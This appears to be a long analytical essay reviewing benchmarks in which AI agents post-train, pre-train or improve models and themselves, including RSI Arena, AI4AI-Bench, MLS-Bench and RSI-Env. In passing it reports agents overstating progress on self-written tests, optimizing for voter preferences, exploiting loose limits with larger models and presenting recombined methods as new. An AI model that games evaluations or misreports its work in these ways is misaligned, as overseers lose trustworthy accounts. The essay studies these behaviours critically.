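#### How much of the gap did they close?

Nvidia had released its own post-trained version of the same base model, which served as the reference. Huang and colleagues measured the progress of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

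$$g_b(m) = 100 \times \frac{s_b(m) - s_b(\text{base})}{s_b(\text{Nvidia}) - s_b(\text{base})}$$

where $s_b$ is the score on that benchmark. If the base model scores 20, Nvidia's version 60 and the agent's model 50, the agent has closed 75% of the gap. A result above 100 means that the agent's model beat Nvidia's. The formula breaks down when the two reference scores are close together, because a difference of one point then looks enormous. Huang and colleagues therefore used only the 12 capability benchmarks on which Nvidia's version led by more than ten points, and took the median.

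| Agent that did the training | GPU-hours used | Median gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
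| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| Nvidia's engineers | – | 100% | 1,094 |

Astra's 76% is a strong result for a broad set of hidden tests, but it comes from a comparison in which Nvidia's version couldn't reason at length before answering. Huang and colleagues switched this ability off because most of the agents' models answered directly. With it on, the gap would be larger on any benchmark where reasoning helps. The 76% also can't be compared with the 36% that Opus 4.6 reached in PostTrainBench. The 36% is a mean (the median for the same results is about 28%), and the base models, budgets and agents differ.

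Agents that used more GPU-hours didn't tend to make more progress on the benchmarks (the correlation across the ten agents was −0.01). Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, when its model answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written. It had used only 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to two others for which the agents had used about 1,000 each. This suggests that the agents were bad at using compute to improve their models, partly because their own tests, some with as few as eight prompts, were too easy or too narrow to show what still needed work. I don't think it shows that compute is unimportant.

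#### Do people agree with the benchmarks?

Visitors to a conference and a website also compared the models. Each visitor asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. Huang and colleagues turned the votes into ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. People like long answers with lists and bold type, so the ratings in the table are statistically adjusted for length and formatting. Astra's model and Nvidia's were level after this adjustment, though Nvidia's led by 1,182 to 1,161 before it.

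Benchmark progress correlated with the unadjusted human ratings at 0.73, so the two measures broadly agreed on which models were good. With only ten models, though, a correlation below about 0.65 could be chance.

Test scores and people's ratings differed most for the model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained. The agent trained it on long worked reasoning, and it scored 66.7 on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 21.7 for Nvidia's model with reasoning off. But people rated it eighth of ten. It often used up its available space on hidden reasoning, so visitors got a short or forced answer.

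A second stage tested whether agents could use this kind of feedback. Each agent received the questions, answers and votes from its own model's comparisons and had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to Nvidia's version in the adjusted human ratings. Benchmark scores changed little. The median change was two percentage points of the gap, although Astra rose from 76% to 87%. The changes in human ratings and benchmark scores had a correlation of −0.19.

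That number is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only ten models. A rough calculation gives a plausible range from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relation could still exist. The individual cases are more informative. DeepSeek's model had lost many votes because its typical answer was 61 tokens long. After the second stage, the typical length was 508 tokens, and the model had gained 172 points in the human rating and four on the benchmarks. The human rating already adjusts for length, so the gain probably reflects content that the shorter answers had left out. MiniMax's model gained 68 points in the human rating but lost 18 on the benchmarks. Most of that loss came from answers that no longer ended in the format the grading software reads, so the model had probably not forgotten much.

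Both measures partly reflect things that have little to do with capability. Models lose benchmark points for omitting a final line, and voters reward presentation. At least one agent noticed the voters' preference, concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and told its model to write more. Safety, which the instruction never mentioned, changed independently of both measures. In the second stage, the score of MiniMax's model rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, where a higher score is worse.

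Neither the benchmarks nor the votes tested whether a model can work towards a goal on its own for hours, so an agent could have closed the whole gap without building a stronger optimizer.

The study also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because agents in the second stage had both the votes and three extra days, and no group had only the extra days.

### Six layers against human-built software

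Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest of the three studies, with one task for each of the six layers from pre-training to cluster orchestration. In each task, an agent starts from minimal code and has 4 to 12 hours on 1 to 16 GPUs, without internet access. They compare its results with those of human-built software running on the same hardware.

Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did best among 11 combinations of model and harness.

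| Layer | Human-built reference | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | OLMo 2 recipe in Megatron-LM | Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 |
| Mid-training | PRISM data mixture | Accuracy after a fixed final stage | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.82 |
| Post-training | Miles | Share of coding tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.99 |
| Inference | SGLang | Simulated income per GPU-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 | 1.41 |
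| Harness | Claude Code | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 |
| Cluster | Nvidia Dynamo | Requests served on time, and completed | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 |

The Singularity-Index is the average of the six ratios, where 1 means equal to the references:

$$\frac{1.11 + 1.82 + 0.99 + 1.41 + 1.07 + 1.11}{6} \approx 1.25$$

The unrounded ratios give the published figure of 1.251. GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex came second with 0.968, and the ten other combinations averaged 0.60. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills to reach "the singularity", which they define as the point where agents can take full charge of AI development.

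Much of the lead comes from mid-training. Without it, the other five ratios average 1.14, and without inference as well, the remaining four average 1.07. The mid-training ratio depends heavily on answer format, as the PostTrainBench scores did. Every submitted model goes through the same short stage of reinforcement learning and is then tested on mathematics, programming and science. Opus 5.5 found in its own trials that its model was writing whole programs where the tests would require functions, so it added practice problems that called for functions. It also trained the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit. More than half of PRISM's tokens were raw web text and code. No model did better than chance on the science questions.

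Noticing how a model will be used and preparing it for that use takes skill, but a ratio of 1.82 doesn't mean Opus 5.5 is 82% better at mid-training than the people who designed PRISM.

The index also gives agents credit for ability the model had before they started. The base model in the post-training task solves 38.4% of the test tasks before any training, so an agent that returned it unchanged would earn a ratio of 0.71. Seven of the eight combinations with open-weight models (models anyone can download) improved it by no more than the noise in the test, yet earned between 0.73 and 0.82. The average of 0.60 across the ten weaker combinations therefore makes them look closer to human-built software than they were. Failures have the opposite effect, because an agent that submits nothing valid scores zero. Six of the 11 combinations scored zero on inference, and one such failure lowers an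 agent's index by up to a sixth of what a reference-level agent would earn.

#### How strong are the references?

The references are respected tools, but most weren't tuned for these tasks. The pre-training recipe is the clearest example. In the same 12 hours, the human-built software performed about twice as many calculations as Opus 5.5's program and trained on about 50% more text, but it produced a worse model. Engineers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training. Opus 5.5 did this over the last 40% of its run, and the reference did it over the last 1.3%. The recipe was designed for a much longer run, and a team with 12 hours would probably have changed it. Zhou and colleagues did try two reference models and keep the better one, but this is a weaker comparison than one against an expert trying to get the best result.

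On the logarithmic scale that the designers of AI4AI-Bench recommend for perplexity, Opus 5.5's advantage of 11% shrinks to about 4%.

The inference result involves a similar asymmetry. SGLang has to run many models for many kinds of user, while Opus 5.5 could write an engine for one model and one type of traffic. Its engine earned 41% more than SGLang from the same chips because it handled queues better, though it didn't generate text faster in the typical case. In the slowest tenth of requests, it cut the wait for the first word from 12 seconds to about half a second. I think the advantage is partly genuine, although the contest is arguably unfair. If an agent can write a custom engine for each new model in a day, a laboratory can have one, whereas human engineers would rarely find the time.

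In post-training, Opus 5.5 matched the reference, which used a recipe written for this specific model. Each system solved 18 tasks that the other didn't. This result has the lowest of the six ratios, but it may be the agent's most convincing because the agent had to build the reinforcement-learning software itself.

#### One run for each result

Opus 5.5's small lead over Claude Code in the harness result depends on one bug fix. Each harness attempted two bug fixes with three different models. The one Opus 5.5 wrote succeeded in three of the six attempts, and Claude Code succeeded in two. Each success adds 1/15, or about 0.067, to the score. Opus 5.5's harness led by 0.030, so without the extra fix it would have scored 0.401, less than Claude Code.

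Such accidents matter because each result appears to come from a single run. The six tasks take 262 GPU-hours at their full time limits, and Zhou and colleagues report about 350 for each agent. The extra hours are enough for grading but not for a second attempt.

Reruns of the inference task give some idea of how much the results could vary, but they used lower reasoning-effort settings, so differences in the results reflect both the setting and chance.

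| Run on the inference task | Income per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, maximum effort | $11.52 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | $11.07 |
| SGLang | $8.18 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | $7.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | $9.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, four lower settings | $1.55 to $6.29 |

Opus 5.5 did much worse at high effort than at medium, apparently because the high-effort run stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours and left out a technique that the medium run had found. If the high-effort run had counted, the model's index would have been about 1.17. The model's overall result is therefore fairly robust to one poor run, but claims about individual layers are not.

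Another rerun tested whether agents can manage helpers. When Zhou and colleagues allowed the agents to delegate to copies of themselves, neither did. When they required at least five delegated jobs, GPT-6.1 Sol's income fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, it had replaced the original server within the first hour, but with helpers it kept the GPUs for itself and delegated small repairs to that server. Opus 5.5, at high effort, gave many of its helpers their own GPU to test on, and its income rose from $7.31 to $10.32. These are also single runs, but large projects normally involve dividing up work, and most benchmarks don't test that.

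The scale is small in every task. The longest training runs take 48 GPU-hours. Two of the three training tasks use models with roughly a billion parameters, and the post-training task uses one with 30 billion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that building a real successor would need far more time and compute. Scale also affects which methods are suitable. A smaller model and an early cut in the learning rate were good decisions for a 12-hour run but may be poor ones for a three-month run.

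### What the tests still decide for the agent

End-to-end tests catch mistakes that separate tests of data selection or coding would miss. In the programming run, Opus 4.5's data and training code were each fine, but together they needed 15 hours and the agent had only 10. Step 5 Preview trained a good model and then made it ineligible.

In all three studies, however, "end to end" describes a single stage. Zhou and colleagues cover six layers but supply fresh inputs for each. The agent pre-trains its own small model, mid-trains one from Meta, post-trains another from the Chinese company Z.ai and writes an inference engine for a fourth. A hidden flaw in its pre-training can't spoil its post-training, which starts from a different model. An index above 1 on six separate layers therefore doesn't rule out the kind of failure o3-mini had in the NanoGPT experiment when it built on its own work.

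The second stage of RSI Arena comes closer to a chain, because every agent had to continue from the model it had trained in the first. None of them failed outright, which is encouraging, but there were only two stages and most benchmark gains were tiny. The same agents also did the work in both stages, with no help from the new models.

People also made the most important choices beforehand. They picked the base model, the hardware, the stage of training and the grading method. The agents had the most freedom in RSI Arena, where their weakness was judging their own progress. After half a day, Gemini 3.8 Flash had produced a mediocre assistant, but it reported that the assistant had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly.

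These missing parts matter to forecasters because they limit how much of a laboratory's work an agent can take over. They are less reassuring for the operator of a mild optimizer. With 19 GPU-hours and $7 of its own model calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash turned a base model that couldn't end its answers into an assistant that closed 41% of the gap to a professional release. This was possible because someone else had already pre-trained the base model, and a restrained system with internet access could download the same one.

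## Do agents invent better training methods or tune existing ones?

The agents in the end-to-end tests mostly trained their models with published methods. They chose data, learning rates and running times, and seldom changed how a model learns. A learning rate that suits one small model may not suit the next. But if an agent finds a better loss (the error figure that training reduces) or update rule (the formula that turns errors into changes to the weights), every later training run can use it, including the training of the agent's successor.

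Chi and colleagues use "hyperparameter" to mean a number that the training method takes as given, such as the learning rate. Tuning means choosing better values for these numbers, while invention means rewriting the method that uses them. The size of an edit doesn't determine which it is, since replacing the loss can take one line and an edit of a thousand lines may not change the learning at all.

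### Cases near the line

A learning-rate schedule, which lowers the learning rate as training goes on, could count as part of the training method or as a setting to tune. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the schedule as part of the method when the task is to design a training optimizer. Chi and colleagues list schedules under algorithm design in their introduction, but they count the learning rate itself as a setting when they sort the agents' work. They also classify data inconsistently, first as a separate level of work and later as part of how the model learns.

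It is hard to tell whether an agent has invented a method or tuned an existing one just from which part of the training setup it changed. In data filtering, for example, deleting 300 broken problems from one dataset helps only the models that train on that dataset, but a reliable rule for spotting broken problems would help with the next dataset too.

It is more useful to ask whether a change still helps when something else changes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applies a version of this test in nanochat, his open-source project for training small chat models. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model that outperforms GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations. Under nanochat's rules, a faster program has to work for models with different numbers of layers. A good schedule could pass this test, and a new loss that works on only one dataset would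 fail a similar test that varied the dataset.

### Do small changes add up?

One objection to this distinction is that a large amount of tuning may be enough. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the best-known example, an agent edits a training program, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster.

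At least one of the 20 changes went beyond tuning existing settings. According to AI Productivity, the agent adjusted the training optimizer's settings, but it also noticed that one part of the network lacked a multiplier. A search over the program's existing numbers could not have found this, because there was no multiplier to adjust.

Human progress on similar problems also comes in small pieces. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes to the record program for training a small GPT-2, each of which saved an estimated half a second to four seconds. METR (2026) considers public records like this one useful evidence because agents' contributions can be compared with human progress over time. In one such comparison, Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, coding agents on a months-long research task mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered only 9.3% of the human progress.

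If an agent could find another 11% speedup ten times in a row, training would become about 2.8 times faster. But each number the agent tunes has a best value, and searching further gains little once the agent is close to it. New components make further gains possible because they bring new numbers to tune. In a later round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and it added two components, "smear" and "backout". Both were already among those 16 changes, so people had invented the components the agent added.

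### Autoresearch against ordinary search programs

Engineers had automatic tuning tools long before language models. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools with language models on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time, and the team ran each one three times. The classical tools could change only 14 numbers. One of them, TPE, models which values have given good results so far and uses that to pick the next ones. Another, CMA-ES, tries a group of settings and shifts the next group towards those that did best.

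| Method | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original program | about 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, limited to the 14 numbers | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 numbers | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free to edit the code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with help from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Chi and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the agent's edits behave like hyperparameter search and lose to both CMA-ES and TPE. That is right for the open-weight Qwen model but understates the performance of Opus 4.6, which did slightly better than CMA-ES and trailed TPE by 0.0002. Results varied by about ten times that much between runs of the same method, so Opus 4.6 and TPE effectively tied.

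Even a tie reflects poorly on Opus 4.6, because it could rewrite the whole program and should have won easily if it had found a much better way to train. But there may be few such methods to find when training a very small model for five minutes, and this was only one task.

In the best combination, CMA-ES proposed every setting and Opus 4.6 could override its proposals on about 30% of trials. An agent with a terminal can install and use a program like TPE, so being weak at tuning by hand doesn't firmly limit what it can build.

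### Rewriting ten training methods

AI4AI-Bench, which Chi and colleagues published in August 2026, consists of ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training method. One fine-tunes a model on programming problems, and another uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Two combine or shrink existing models without training.

An agent has four hours on one GPU to read the code, rewrite it and test its ideas on a quick proxy measure. The researchers then discard any model it has trained, so that the score depends on the method in its code. They run that code from a clean start for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator that the agent could not use. They put the repository's original code through the same procedure.

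To place each result $x$ on their common scale from 0 to 1, Chi and colleagues use this formula:

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1 \times \dfrac{\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_{\perp})}{\varphi(x_b) - \varphi(x_{\perp})} & \text{if } x \text{ is no better than } x_b \\[2ex] 0.1 + 0.9 \times \dfrac{\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_b)}{\varphi(x^*) - \varphi(x_b)} & \text{if } x \text{ is better than } x_b \end{cases}$$

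- $x_{\perp}$ is the result of a model that knows nothing about the task.
- $x_b$ is the result of the repository's original method.
- $x^*$ is a perfect result.
- $\varphi$ puts the measure on a suitable scale on which higher is better. For perplexity it is the negative logarithm, and for most of the other measures it leaves the number unchanged.

In the pruning task, the method has to remove about 70% of a language model's weights while harming its predictions as little as possible. The original method leaves a perplexity of 53.4, and 1 is perfect. One submission reached 16.2, which is 71% of the distance on the raw scale. But perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, so the logarithm gives the fairer figure:

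$$\frac{\ln 53.4 - \ln 16.2}{\ln 53.4 - \ln 1} = \frac{3.98 - 2.79}{3.98} \approx 30\%$$

The submission's score is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

Chi and colleagues tested six models at various effort settings, for 29 configurations. The mean score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent left the repository with a worse method than the original, or with nothing usable.

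These scores look worse than they are because a perfect score is out of reach on most of the tasks. To score 1.0 on weight averaging, a combined model would have to classify every image in a hard test set correctly. The best submission raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1% and scored 0.143. No human expert attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether that result is excellent or mediocre. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Sokoban and pruning averaged about 0.34 and 0.33 across the 29 configurations, while the other eight tasks together averaged about 0.12, barely above the original methods.

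### What the agents changed

Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify the changes in the submitted code. Of the 263 submissions with a change it could classify, 141 changed only the length of training, the hyperparameters, which saved version to keep, or how many weights to train. The other 122 changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the update rule, the data or the signal indicating what is right. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

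Of the 263 submissions, 253 changed how long the program trains or how often it saves. This was often sensible. For example, the original Sokoban method finished in 46 minutes, although the rules allowed 12 hours.

Changing how a model learns is also much easier than inventing a method. The submissions with perfect scores on Sokoban replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves. This is an old technique that works here because a simple program can solve the puzzles. Nobody has a program that can find the right moves in AI research, so an agent that had to train its own successor could not use the same approach. In pruning, one agent brought the perplexity down to about 13 by training the pruned model to copy the original, which is also a standard technique. These agents chose well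 among known methods but did not invent new ones.

### Does changing the method cause the higher score?

The gap of 0.100 between the two groups could mean that changing how a model learns improves scores, or that stronger agents do this more often and would have scored well anyway. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign agents to the groups at random. Their checks rule out some simple explanations. Without the Sokoban task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, and the gap is in the same direction for four of the five models they included.

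The effort setting gives better evidence about causes because the researchers chose it. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Only the three GPT-5.6 models have the lowest setting, but their combined average also rose at every step. Claude Opus 5, however, scored lower at maximum effort (0.225) than at medium (0.288).

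Chi and colleagues conclude that higher effort helps because it makes agents more willing to attempt useful changes, not because it improves the attempts. A rough calculation supports only part of this. If changing how the model learns added 0.100 to a score, a rise of 56 percentage points in the share of agents that do it would raise the mean by about 0.056. The mean actually rose by 0.102, so almost half of the increase must have come from something else. More testing and fewer complete failures may explain it. Among the GPT-5.6 models, a typical agent tested its work 4 times at the lowest effort setting and 16 times at the highest. Of the 19 complete failures, 12 occurred at the two lowest settings.

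Researchers could settle the question by running one agent at one effort setting and randomly telling it either to change how the model learns or to leave that alone. In a related experiment, Lyu and colleagues prompted agents either to invent a new method or to make engineering improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both prompts, while the three weaker models tended to do better with the engineering prompt. For those models at least, trying to invent something seems to have lowered the score, which suggests that part of the gap in AI4AI-Bench reflects which agents choose to try inventing a method.

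### 140 components with the shortcuts closed

MLS-Bench (Lyu et al., May 2026) has 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent tries to improve one component, such as a loss or a training optimizer. The agent can read complete code for at least three human methods, including the strongest one the researchers could reproduce. It has 20 actions, at most three of which can be tests, and cannot search the web. The final score depends on at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, so a trick that works in only one scores poorly.

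An agent could get a better result without a better method by using a larger model or by changing something outside the component. Lyu and colleagues therefore limit which lines it can edit. They make the editable region just large enough to implement every known strong method, and check that each still reaches its published performance. They also keep shared settings, such as the number of passes through the data, within fixed ranges. If the agent can change the model's structure, the evaluator counts the trainable weights and rejects a model above the limit.

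The limit on the number of weights turned out to be necessary. When the researchers removed it, some agents submitted larger models, and a few of these beat the best human methods. Giving agents more freedom to edit the code didn't help. They often used it to make irrelevant changes that worsened their results.

On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average 42.6 over the whole benchmark because different methods win on different measures. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0. Agents did beat the human methods in four of the 12 areas:

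| Area | Best human methods | Best agent | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 44.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Language models | 43.7 | 43.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The result in optimization and theory is the most interesting for building successors, because this area includes the design of training optimizers and three of the five models beat the human methods there. The language-model result is a tie. The table slightly overstates the agents' performance, since it shows the best of five models in each area. An agent that matched the best model in every area would still average only 39.5.

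These models are from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. The comparison is also demanding, because the human methods are the best a research community has produced and the agent gets three tests.

Experts who reviewed the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods available to them and presented the result as new. Few parts were really new, and the agents usually gave no reason why those should work. Many human papers also combine known parts, so recombination is not a serious fault in itself. A combination that works in several settings is useful for later training runs regardless of who invented its parts.

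#### Letting the agent run its own experiments

In five of the language-model tasks, an agent normally gets three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues replaced the first two runs with a compute budget that the agent could divide as it liked among up to 20 tests on models of four sizes. Compute is measured as parameters times training tokens, so one full run uses almost as much compute as seven runs of the smallest model, which has 51 million parameters, on the same amount of text.

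Researchers run small experiments because they use fewer resources, and the agents could still have chosen to test at full size. Yet four of the five agents did worse than before. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Opus 4.6, which used its budget faster and faster, was among those that did worse. With only five tasks, chance may explain some of this. But the agents in the shadow evaluations also used their resources badly, and in a real laboratory nobody else would plan the experiments for them.

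More attempts didn't make up for poor planning. Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro evolve a population of programs and showed it two of the three settings. Its scores held up or improved on those two but fell on the hidden one, because the search had found programs that suited the visible settings.

### Why one benchmark looks so low and the other so high

Scores from Chi and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues can't be compared directly because the two scales place human work at different points. The human-built reference scores 0.1 on Chi and colleagues' scale, which ends at 1, and 1 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Chi and colleagues report a best average of 0.250, and Zhou and colleagues report an index of 1.25 for Claude Opus 5.5, so both results are above the human-built reference.

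Three of Zhou and colleagues' six tasks involve training and have a natural perfect score, so Chi and colleagues' formula can be applied to Opus 5.5's results on them. In pre-training, for example, Opus 5.5 closes about 4% of the logarithmic distance from the reference to a perfect score, which gives a score of about 0.14.

| Task | Ratio to the human-built reference | Score by AI4AI-Bench's formula |
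|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Mid-training | 1.82 | 0.26 |
| Post-training | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Average | 1.31 | 0.16 |

The converted average of 0.16 is close to AI4AI-Bench's mean of 0.166, so the difference in scales alone could explain most of the apparent conflict. The tasks differ too much to conclude that the two benchmarks are equally hard.

The models also differ, because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in AI4AI-Bench. But both teams tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and it did better relative to the human work in AI4AI-Bench, despite that benchmark's discouraging headline. There it averaged 0.250, well above the original methods' 0.1, and beat the original method in about three-quarters of its attempts. On Zhou and colleagues' index it scored 0.80, below the human-built software, mainly because its inference engine did very badly.

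The human work also differs, since research code is usually less polished than the mature software in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. But an agent can beat either kind of code by adapting the original training recipe to the time available.

The teams also define success differently. Zhou and colleagues give credit for any valid route to a better system, including faster code, a smaller model or better data. Opus 5.5 made good decisions when it cut the learning rate early and chose a mid-training mixture that was 97% worked reasoning, but it was using existing methods. AI4AI-Bench's score also rewards such changes, and only the classification of the submitted code separates them from changes to how the model learns. MLS-Bench has the strictest rules of the three benchmarks, and its agents on average fell short of the best human methods. An agent can therefore build a system that beats good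 human software without inventing anything, which is roughly what Opus 5.5 seems to have done.

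## Has an AI system built something more capable than itself?

Opus 5.5 trained models that beat some human-built references, but it is far more capable than any of the models it trained. Most tests of successor-building likewise have a strong agent improve a much weaker model. A few studies compare the new system with its builder, which is the hardest of the three reference systems to beat. In some of these studies, AI systems produced versions of themselves that scored higher on particular tests. None shows an AI system building a broadly better system that then built an even better one.

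### Teaching a weaker model

A strong agent can easily improve a weak model by training it to imitate worked solutions, which the agent can write itself or collect from other strong models.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, used this method to teach a model to do post-training. They gave frontier models 281 training tasks and recorded the sessions. They discarded sessions that showed bad habits, looked like cheating or failed to improve the model being trained, then fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the remaining 324. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0. Among frontier models in the same setup, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8, GLM-5.2 29.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.4.

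Copying a teacher model can improve a student model only up to the teacher's level. A model that trains on its own typical answers mostly learns to give the answers it already gives.

An AI system can build something more capable than itself if it has another source of information, such as a reliable way to check its answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 50 attempts, at least one will almost certainly work, and automatic tests can identify the working solutions. Training the model on those solutions can raise its success rate well above 10% without a stronger teacher. More computing power and human-made data can also help.

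### When the student is the builder

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of experiment. In the main one, four frontier agents designed training data for the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They chose the data and a few settings, while the training software, starting model and evaluation stayed fixed. Every agent could get example solutions from Claude Opus 4.8. The best agent raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 12% to 46%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model already scored 61%. Two of the four agents lowered that score, and the best raised it to 65%.

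In a smaller experiment, Kimi K2.6 designed training data for a copy of itself. The test was 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems.

| Attempt | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 solved problems, long training | Stopped early |
| 2 | The same, shorter training | 8% |
| 3 | 300 short solutions based on known fixes | 10% |
| 4 | Longer solutions, gentler training | 21% |
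| 5 | 10 of Kimi's own successful attempts | 16% |
| 6 | One tiny example, almost no training | 22% |
| 7 | 300 solutions in a corrected format | 21% |
| – | Kimi K2.6 without further training | 33% |

The agent found and fixed real mistakes, such as data in its second attempt that was missing the messages showing what each command returned. But its best attempt was the one that changed the model least, so the agent had mainly learned to damage the model less.

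The model from that best attempt had almost no further training, so it should have scored about the same as the original, but it scored 11 points lower. With 100 tasks, chance could explain part of the gap, or the trained versions may have run under slightly different conditions. The training may therefore have done less harm than the table suggests, but there is no sign that it helped. The fixed training software allowed only imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the agent used just ten of its own successes.

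Meng and colleagues also report that agents rarely used feedback to improve steadily. Of the 24 main runs, 18 ended with an attempt that scored below the run's best. Attempts in random order would give roughly the same result, since a typical run had four or five and each would be equally likely to be the best.

### When the product takes over from the builder

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let each new version of the system do the next round of building, whereas the original model did all the work in the Kimi experiment. The starting system was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, in a minimal harness. The system had ten rounds of up to three hours each to improve itself by rewriting the harness, training the model or both. Each new version inherited the earlier notes and code.

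Software outside the system's control installed any version that loaded and ran, whether or not it was better. In the four runs below, the system received only a general goal and no information about which benchmarks the researchers would use.

| Goal of the run | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA | Mean | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% | 53.2% | – |
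| General improvement | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% | 54.0% | Harness |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% | 52.3% | Harness and weights |
| Tool use | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% | 58.7% | Harness |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 53.3% | Harness and weights |

The knowledge run is the main evidence for repeated self-improvement. A new harness raised the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82.0% to 85.0% with the original weights. The system in that harness then wrote 48 training examples and trained a new model on them, which scored 88.0%. Over the same run, the score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. The SimpleQA gain is about 30 of 500 questions and the GPQA Diamond loss about 24 of 198, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The final system was better than its builder at recalling facts but worse at science,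 and its mean score over the four tests had barely changed.

Other gains come from very few questions. AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, and the researchers ran each one three times. The rise from 53.3% to 56.7% in the general run means 51 correct answers out of 90 instead of 48. In the tool-use run, the target score on Terminal-Bench rose from 12.4% to 14.6%, or from 11 tasks solved to 13. That run has the best mean in the table, but about three-quarters of its improvement comes from AIME.

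Most of the changes were to the harness. Only two of the four runs trained new weights, each once. This affects how far the process can go, because a better harness makes fuller use of a model's existing abilities, while new weights can add abilities.

The knowledge run also can't show that the handover helped. The original system might have produced an equally good model if it had written the 48 examples itself. The loop Good described requires the improved system to be a better builder, but two improvements in a row could happen without that.

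Qu and colleagues compared these runs with runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra improved the same starting system from outside. The stronger models were not consistently better at improving it in this experiment. In runs without benchmark feedback, they stopped after one to seven of their 30 hours and never trained new weights.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A harness is ordinary code, so an agent that programs well can rewrite its own. The best-known example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses experiments instead.

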